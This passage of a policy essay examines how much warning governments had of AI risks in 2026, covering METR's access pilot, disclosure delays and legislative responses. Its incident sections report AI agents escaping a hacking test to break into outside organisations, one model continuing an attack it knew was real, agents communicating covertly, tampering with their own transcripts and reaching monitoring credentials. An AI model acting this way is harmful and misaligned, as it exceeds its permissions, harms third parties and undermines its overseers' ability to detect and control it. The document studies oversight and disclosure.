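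AI progress might also speed up only on tasks such as finding more efficient algorithms, and not in medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It would trigger many of the proposed indicators without necessarily making AI transformative.

Waiting for visible acceleration could also be a mistake. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a number similar to the reproduction number of an infectious disease. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. In this model, the number can pass 1 at any level of ability and before anyone notices progress speeding up. Progress can also be fast when the number is below 1. A government that watched only the speed of progress could miss the start of an intelligence explosion or raise a false alarm, so it would also need to know how much each new model helps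 to build the next.

### METR's experiment with access

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which appeared in May. The companies also answered a questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one. The companies decided which confidential facts METR could publish, but they had no right to veto the public report.

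METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a single model before its release, so it could examine models that the public might never use and repeat the assessment on a regular schedule. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have withstood a determined effort to shut them down.

Outside tests of released models could not have supported a conclusion about the companies' best internal systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its broad analysis and deep access allowed METR to put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Companies also privately reported incidents to METR. METR found that when results were easy to check, agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, but that they were much weaker at strategic judgement.

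Some of the most valuable information was about how the models work. All four companies said they didn't use designs that let a model reason in a form people can't read, which was reassuring for anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning. But the answers applied only to the models of February and March. By September, GPT-6 Astra could do more without written reasoning than researchers had forecast, so a government relying on the earlier answers would have needed to ask again.

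The companies took part voluntarily, and any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it did so before approving the release of its confidential information. So outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company began the process and left. A company with something alarming to hide would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the published results might make the industry look safer than it is.

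Companies could also remove or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR pointed out a removal only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgment was subjective, and that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

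METR says it made some of these choices because it needs good relations with the companies. A reader commenting on the report wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. A regulator with a legal right to enter would not have this problem. Still, METR had more independence here than it did a month later with GPT-5.6 Sol, when it needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

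Better terms would not have solved every problem. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to the risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions. METR therefore had to plan its argument before writing its questions, so it could ask about dangers it had already thought of but had little chance of discovering new ones. It could not even make a request as basic as "describe your training process in detail." A friend of Cotra's compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

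The answers went through lawyers and communications staff before they reached METR. For months afterwards, only a small group there could see and discuss all the information. When the group could talk to other researchers, those researchers raised many considerations the group hadn't thought of. Secrecy therefore made the analysis worse as well as slower. Cotra would prefer outsiders to see nearly everything the companies' own researchers see, but expects to have to settle for less.

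A separate exercise at Anthropic avoided part of this problem. A METR researcher spent three weeks working inside the company with access to its internal systems, so he could test its monitoring software himself instead of asking how well it worked. He found weaknesses in it, but he too had to keep what he was learning confidential, even in meetings with his own manager.

The pilot shows that outsiders with access can learn important things about internal models, at least when they know what to ask. It's less useful as a warning system, because the public report came out nine weeks after the assessment period ended and a single round can't show how quickly anything is changing. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. If METR asks the same companies the same questions, the changes in their answers may be the most informative part.

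## How much warning the incidents of 2026 gave

METR and the companies agreed the terms of their pilot in advance. Outsiders also got information in less orderly ways in 2026, when the companies' models broke into other organisations' computer systems and the companies had to decide whom to tell. These cases show how long outsiders waited to hear about something that had already happened. They are weaker evidence of how early outsiders hear that a dangerous capability is coming, since a company can report every accident promptly and still surprise everyone with its next model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures about their strongest models before release are better evidence of that.

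### How long the break-ins took to come out

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached non-public files on a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Models from Anthropic and Google each broke into three organisations during tests involving Irregular, a security firm, after a mistake left the models connected to the internet.

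The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The Anthropic dates come from the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). For the Medicare case, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. Google confirmed its incidents to reporters, including Sabin, who wrote *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

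| Case | Event | Developer knew | Those affected knew | Public knew | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July; learned on 20 July that OpenAI's models were probably responsible | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face found the break-in, and the two companies traced it to OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States) | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September; staff saw the email on 11 September | 24 September | OpenAI, reviewing old records |
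| Anthropic's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one organisation Anthropic could not reach | 30 July | Anthropic, reviewing old records |
| Google's tests | May | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September | Irregular alerted Google |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, and the public knew whose models were responsible within ten days of the start of the break-in. The Medicare case took 97 days to become public, Anthropic's earliest incident took at least 91, and Google's took at least 110.

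Several organisations contributed to the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach in its records and then at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

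Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Early accounts can contain mistakes. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, on the day of the announcement, Australia's deputy prime minister described the agent's dealings with three other public bodies as entirely normal. The later timeline includes the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. But an agency can correct a mistake like that within weeks, and it has to know about a security flaw before it can fix it.

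Google, by contrast, had not publicly disclosed its incidents when the Wall Street Journal asked about them, though it had known for about seven weeks. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports Google's view that they did not warrant public disclosure because they caused no harm. Google said its model had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. The company contacted the affected firms, and a spokesperson told reporters that it had also notified authorities, so officials may have known well before the public did.

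Google's argument is reasonable if disclosure is meant only to help victims. But outsiders also want to know how often models go beyond their instructions and whether they stop, and harmless cases are useful evidence on both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, while a newer Anthropic model stopped. Anyone judging whether models are getting better at stopping also needed Google's three cases.

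### How one disclosure led to the others

The other three cases might still be secret if Hugging Face had not caught the July break-in. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know which model was involved. Three days later OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's network. The investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which was dealing with the same stolen credentials. OpenAI had evidence that the attack came from its models before it understood what they had done.

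OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant companies in late July. After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI also reviewed its models' past behaviour more widely and found the Medicare breach.

Anthropic says it began reviewing its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report to one regulator instead, Anthropic would have had no particular reason to check them unless the regulator passed on a warning. This is a good argument for making some incidents public rather than reporting them only to government.

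### What a reporting deadline would have changed

A legal deadline mainly shortens the time between a company's discovery and its report. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare case and run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. California's 15-day limit would have required a report 14 days earlier than OpenAI's. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

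A 72-hour limit would have made no difference in two of the other cases. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. A limit might have sped up Google's report to officials, but outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing when Google notified them. It would also have helped only if Google had accepted that a harmless incident was reportable.

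So a reporting deadline alone would have had a modest effect in these four cases. Australia's government has since accepted a review that recommends immediate compulsory reporting, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends. This would have addressed the worst part of OpenAI's conduct in the Medicare case, but it still depends on the company noticing the incident.

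### When the developer doesn't know

For more than two months, Anthropic did not know that its models had broken into other people's systems. If a government inspector had asked in June whether a Claude model had ever reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off, Anthropic's staff could have answered "no" in good faith and been wrong. METR's pilot, which relied partly on questionnaires, was open to the same kind of error.

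Anthropic already had the evidence in its records. When it finally reviewed 141,006 test runs, it found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the second. Six of the runs had led to a break-in. A rule requiring companies to check their test records every month could therefore have exposed the earliest incident in May, without any outsider entering the company.

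The search is harder at OpenAI. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company is spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips. The search goes back to November 2025. A frontier developer can afford the bill of about $15 million a month. A legislature that wants such searches would have to decide how far back they must go and what they must look for.

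A reporting duty that begins only when a company discovers something also gives the company a reason not to look. Anthropic searched quickly and publicised the results, and it got worse headlines than a developer that hadn't searched. If the law punishes late reports but not failure to check, cautious company lawyers may advise against reviewing old records.

Some OpenAI staff knew before July that something was wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and getting unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In response to another alarm on 5 July, six days before the break-in, OpenAI took a compromised system offline, repaired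 it, and resumed testing on 7 July. The people responding in July had not grasped how extensively the agents were communicating.

An outside assessor who had heard about the observations in May might have asked the right question, but that is far from certain. Staff who run tests of hacking ability expect to see alarming behaviour, and OpenAI's own responders looked at the June activity and let it continue. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In hindsight, it is also easy to pick out the three signals that mattered. To judge whether an assessor could have done better, one would need to know how many similar alarms OpenAI received that spring and how many came to nothing.

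A fixed rule would have left less to judgement. If any unauthorised internet access had automatically stopped the test and been reported to a senior manager, OpenAI would have had to deal with the problem in May. The rule would have interrupted more tests, some for trivial reasons, but that would have been less disruptive than what followed, which included stopping all work on the model mainly responsible.

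Better records would only partly solve the problem, because models can interfere with them. Chan and colleagues note that the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A company that plans to find incidents by reviewing old records therefore has to keep those records where its models can't reach them.

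### Whether the victims can notice for themselves

Potential victims can also reduce their dependence on developers. Hugging Face did so by using AI to pick out real threats from its daily security alerts. Its investigators then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one, so they blocked the requests. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers.

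Few other victims did as well at detecting breaches. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed anything. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why government systems had missed it.

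A government can improve the monitoring of its own websites without any access to AI companies, and the improvement will help whoever the next attacker is. This looks like one of the better uses of money for anyone worried about hacking by AI, but it can't fully replace information from developers. On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was a criminal using an open-weight model or something else. The most important fact for AI policy, that a leading developer had lost control of an unreleased model, had to come from OpenAI.

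### How representative these cases are

Four cases are too few to support an average, and they are not independent. Two came from Irregular's tests, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the Hugging Face break-in. The four are also a small share of the incidents so far. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Meta has also disclosed a break-in during tests, and Anthropic reported a fourth incident after a researcher resigned over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

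The delays in the table probably make disclosure look faster than it is. The table includes only incidents that somebody has found and published, and an incident from March that is still unknown would already have gone undisclosed for longer than any of the four. Companies that search hard and publish what they find will also seem more dangerous than companies that don't.

All four cases arose while developers were testing their models, and the models in at least three of them lacked some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their usual safeguards would have detected or blocked the behaviour. If that's right, the cases are weak evidence of how often released models break into systems. They are better evidence of the risks of internal deployment, where a company's staff may use a model before the safeguards are ready.

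These incidents also had victims who might notice and complain. If a developer's AI systems doubled the speed of its research, outsiders would find no strange files on a server, and journalists would have no affected organisations to call. Outsiders would therefore probably learn about a research acceleration more slowly than they learned about the break-ins, unless somebody required the company to report it.

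### Warning before a capability arrives

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of how much lead time the public had. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September and began giving the model to selected customers on 3 September. The public therefore had 27 days' warning that a model with this capability might be coming, with confirmation only two days before the release.

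Twenty-seven days is enough time for a hospital to install overdue software updates or for officials to call the companies that run the power grid, but not enough to pass a law or recruit a testing team. Australia's government took nine days just to forward OpenAI's email from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

OpenAI deserves some credit for speaking while still unsure. If it had waited for a definite answer, only two of the 27 days would have been left. But an uncertain warning is harder to act on, and a minister who closes a service for emergency repairs will look foolish if the model turns out to be ordinary. The if-then triggers described earlier would help, provided officials had decided beforehand that "cannot rule out" was enough to start the cheaper measures.

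With more visibility into OpenAI's work, a government might have been warned earlier. On 19 July, an internal model from the same family as Astra gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. That was 19 days before the company's statement about Astra and 46 days before the first release, but OpenAI didn't publish this detail until 26 August. OpenAI stresses that the model's later training was different and that it was not meant for release, so the incident didn't prove anything about Astra. Still, a government team that heard about it in July could have asked for Astra's test results and begun preparing.

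The lead time also depended on which event the warning was about. OpenAI limited access to Astra's full hacking abilities, so criminals could not simply buy them on 3 September. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to soon reach abilities comparable to those in the Hugging Face case. That probably gives defenders a few months to prepare for criminals using open-weight models. The August warning gave no lead time for accidents inside OpenAI, because OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face.

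Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became known through an error that exposed nearly 3,000 of the company's unpublished files on 26 March. Digital Applied, a business blog, reports that draft documents among them described a model called Mythos that posed "unprecedented cybersecurity risks". In this case the developer evidently already believed the model was dangerous when it wrote the drafts, so a duty to report alarming capabilities before release could have given officials the information without a leak, and perhaps sooner.

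Anthropic then limited who could use Mythos Preview. A limited release creates lead time, because defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. The benefit goes mostly to organisations with access. A small hospital without access learns that a dangerous model exists but can't use it to check its own systems, so it has to wait for its software suppliers to find the flaws and release patches.

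## Whether governments act on early warnings

Governments can fail to act on a warning even when it reaches them in time. This is the most serious objection to the third premise, because it would apply even if every developer reported honestly and promptly. Governments have often mishandled good warnings about wars and epidemics, and those cases suggest what a warning about AI would need to be effective.

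### Warnings outside AI

Richard Betts, an American scholar of intelligence, examined surprise attacks in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He found that the people who collected the facts seldom made the worst mistakes. More often, leaders discounted relevant warnings because they were busy or because the warnings conflicted with what they already believed. He also doubted that more sensitive warning systems would solve the problem, because they miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and people respond less to each new alarm. For example, Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973, when an Egyptian attack seemed likely, but none came. That October, its intelligence chiefs explained away similar preparations until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

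In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto object to blaming failed warnings about armed conflict solely on leaders' lack of will to act. They see a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because the recipient distrusts the source, because the warning is vague, or because it doesn't point to anything the recipient could do. They also caution that warnings look much clearer once everyone knows which ones were right.

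Britain and South Korea had very different experiences preparing for a pandemic before 2020. In October 2016, Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and officials concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, they had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), found that planning for a no-deal Brexit had taken staff away from this work, and that Britain had prepared for influenza, which was the wrong disease.

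In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. Afterwards the country changed its law so that regulators could approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases of Covid-19, officials asked companies to develop a test. They approved the first one eight days later.

Both governments knew that a pandemic was likely eventually. South Korea had also recently suffered for being unprepared, and had settled in advance who could approve a test and how. So a warning seems most likely to work if the recipient trusts its source, it points to a particular action, and somebody already has the power to take that action. A painful recent experience also helps. These are only a few cases, and successful warnings are easy to overlook because the disaster never happens.

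### How long AI rules take to start

The main rules for frontier developers took between three months and four years to produce their first duty.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | First main duty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting order | No public draft | October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 months from adoption |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
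| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed the legislature by early June 2026 | July 2026 | Audits from 2028 | At least 18 months from passage |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |

These periods are only rough measures of response time, because the lawmakers were not responding to one particular warning. The starting dates are also debatable. Counting from February 2024, when California's legislature began work on the vetoed SB 1047, would nearly double the state's figure. The EU's figure may be too high, since the European Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them later. But the Commission could not fine companies for breaking those rules until August 2026.

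No legislature could have responded within the lead times of 2026. The public had 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release, and California, the fastest of the legislatures, took about 13 times as long. Kokotajlo guesses that outsiders might have gained three to nine months if they had known about a model from the moment it existed inside the company, but that is still less time than any of these laws took.

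Only the federal order would have fitted. It was quick because President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, an existing law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, and that stopped the information collection.

Passing a law takes time, but a government goes through that delay only once. After New York's reporting duties begin, officials should hear of a serious incident within 72 hours. This is a good argument for passing reporting laws before anyone needs them, provided the laws cover the right things.

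American and European rules may not adequately cover AI systems that companies use only internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper found several ways such systems could escape the rules. Some definitions leave it unclear whether an internal system is covered. Companies often assess a model at a fixed moment, such as its release, though an internal system may keep changing. Regulators also depend on the company to tell them what it is running. A developer could therefore comply with a law on release day, then spend six months improving a system that the assessment didn't examine.

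How quickly a government needs to respond also depends on the danger. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up cyber defence as much as cyberattacks, because both are mostly digital. Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Even if AI could help design a vaccine as fast as a virus, the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. Four weeks' notice would therefore be almost useless for vaccinating a country.

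### Three quick responses in 2026

The American government can act within a day. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations. Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got the model to give restricted information about cyberattacks. Other reported reasons for the government's response included concerns about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026).

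On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. A letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. According to Fortune (2026), the letter required government approval before anyone abroad or any foreign national could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

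The controls lasted 18 days, and customers got Fable back on the nineteenth day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single safety filter that blocked the technique Amazon's researchers had found.

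The information behind this decision came from one company's private warning to the government about another company's product, not from a reporting law or a public disaster. The warning met most of the conditions that mattered in earlier cases, since officials trusted the source, had an obvious action to take, and could use existing export-control powers.

But it was probably a poor decision. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Fortune reports that officials continued to think the technique unlocked dangerous abilities. However, Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon researchers' paper, agreed with Anthropic. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used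 Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the researchers had used only publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. She called the controls an overreaction that harmed defenders, who need to use AI in this way.

The government did have access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and others to test the safeguards for thousands of hours before release. This testing evidently didn't give the officials who made the decision enough confidence to treat Amazon's warning as minor. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark had feared this gap between testers and decision-makers.

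Officials also had no agreed way to judge how serious such a finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
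- How easily can someone find out about it?

Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. Companies that want to keep selling their models shouldn't set this scale alone. But if officials had agreed on a similar scale in May, they could have debated a score on 12 June.

The White House's scheme for testing models before release was slower, and followed Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview. In early May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an order on reviewing new models. The next day the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Trump signed the order on 2 June, 68 days after Anthropic's leaked drafts revealed the model.

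This is the best example from 2026 of a government changing its position because of information about a dangerous capability, before that capability had caused a known disaster. The change was substantial, since the administration had spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety policies. But the resulting scheme is voluntary and secret. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that outsiders therefore can't verify the process, which makes it hard to tell whether the scheme has changed any release.

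On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It asks for measures such as internal and external safety auditors, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord came only 75 days after Hugging Face announced that an AI system had attacked the company, and followed further disclosures and public warnings from AI executives. Public shock probably did more to bring this about than legally required company reports, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the executives' lobbying.

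### Congress after the break-ins

Congress has been much slower. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Mollenkamp reported that the 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it could displace all three state laws on frontier developers.

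The sponsors then introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June draft that already included incident reporting and independent verification, so those provisions predate OpenAI's announcement of its role in the Hugging Face break-in, which came two days before the bill went to committee.

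Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after a serious incident. But it might not apply to the break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI published its technical report a month after the bill was introduced, so the sponsors wrote the bill without knowing much of what had happened.

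Lawmakers could have corrected this later. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate also left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

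Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Some of them were probably thinking about electricity bills, since voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

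On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. That would address the main gap in current reporting laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. On 4 December, the Associated Press still found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

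The original FRONTIER Act has some useful answers to the problem Betts described. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the biggest developers would have to hire outside bodies, licensed by the Commerce Department, that could access unredacted records at any time. If such a body decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding.

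The warning would therefore go straight to someone with the power to act on it. Officials would usually have to notify the developer before issuing an order and give it a chance to fix the problem. The developer could also demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic didn't get such a hearing in June. But the act might not have prevented the June shutdown, because it limits only orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration could cite another national security reason and use export controls again.

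The threshold is also high. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Medicare breach would fall far short of this. An AI system that doubled the speed of a company's research might not qualify either, unless officials could connect it to a specific danger. So this emergency power may do little against an intelligence explosion until the explosion is well under way.

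Even if the new Congress passed the act quickly, there would be a long wait, because the act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main rules. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, that deadline would fall in late August, almost fifteen months after the first draft.

### What more information could fix

Governments could respond slowly because they lack information, powers prepared in advance, or the will to act, and more visibility into AI development directly addresses only the lack of information. In 2026, poor information seems to have caused mistakes more often than it caused delay. Officials misjudged what Amazon had found, and the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act wrote definitions that might not cover the incident that prompted it. Better technical advice could have helped in both cases.

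Legal powers prepared in advance explain more of the difference in speed. Export controls took effect within hours because the law behind them already existed, whereas California needed a year to create a new duty. But the June controls were crude. The government wanted to stop criminals from misusing Fable, but the controls restricted access by nationality, and so they also cut off American hospitals and banks. Reports from developers would not have given the government a better tool, although they might have shown in advance that it needed one.

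Political will is the hardest to judge, because people can blame almost any inaction on a lack of it. By December, American lawmakers knew about a long list of break-ins. In an Associated Press poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The FRONTIER Act stalled partly because members of Congress disagreed about whether federal law should replace state law. Members who want different laws don't lack will, and another incident report won't resolve that disagreement. More evidence would be more useful for persuading a legislator who doubts that the danger is real.

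Information can also influence a government's willingness to act, as it did at the White House with Mythos. Australia's government announced its planned AI law 47 days after the public learned of the Medicare breach. In both cases, the government responded to an identifiable event involving a named company. A gradual rise in the share of research that AI does would be less vivid, even if it mattered more.

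Sarma and colleagues argue that officials also neglect forecasts because the forecasts rarely show how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of AGI by some date still doesn't know whether hiring inspectors would help. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that compare policies, and contingency plans with observable triggers for reconsidering them. Their example triggers are AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

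Either trigger could be met soon. At the rate reported from METR's newest tasks, the best models could go from handling tasks of one working week to tasks of three in about six months. Anthropic's own figure for research automation had already reached 26% in August, though its definition may differ from that of Sarma and colleagues. A government that adopted these triggers now might have to use them in 2027. But they would only prompt officials to revise their assumptions unless the government made them if-then triggers by attaching an action to each, such as sending assessors into the company.

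### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that any evidence will produce agreement in time. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he discusses an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room, and 75% of those who sat alone reported it. Only 10% did when each student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke.

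The students who had company could see the smoke as well as those who were alone, but they also saw two people staying calm. Yudkowsky argues that this is why fire alarms matter. An alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are drills or mistakes. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky thinks there will be no unmistakable sign that AGI is close. After each advance, respected people will be able to say that AGI is still decades away, and they may sincerely believe it. Even the people building a technology can be badly wrong about how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who waits for such a sign before preparing will wait too long.

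Cotra described an experience to 80,000 Hours that supports him. She sat on a panel of about ten people at a conference in New York, and most of them expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can. Most also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked about this, they switched to a weaker idea of AGI, and some said it more or less existed already. So even an announcement that AGI had arrived might not work as an alarm, because listeners could take the term to mean something less dramatic.

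Cotra is more hopeful about measurements. She argues that official, undisputed figures influence policy in a way that rumours don't, which partly answers Yudkowsky. A confidential briefing may convince a senator that AI research is accelerating, but she doesn't know whether her colleagues believe it, and she may keep quiet for fear of looking gullible. If a company has to publish the figure, she knows that her colleagues and voters have seen it too.

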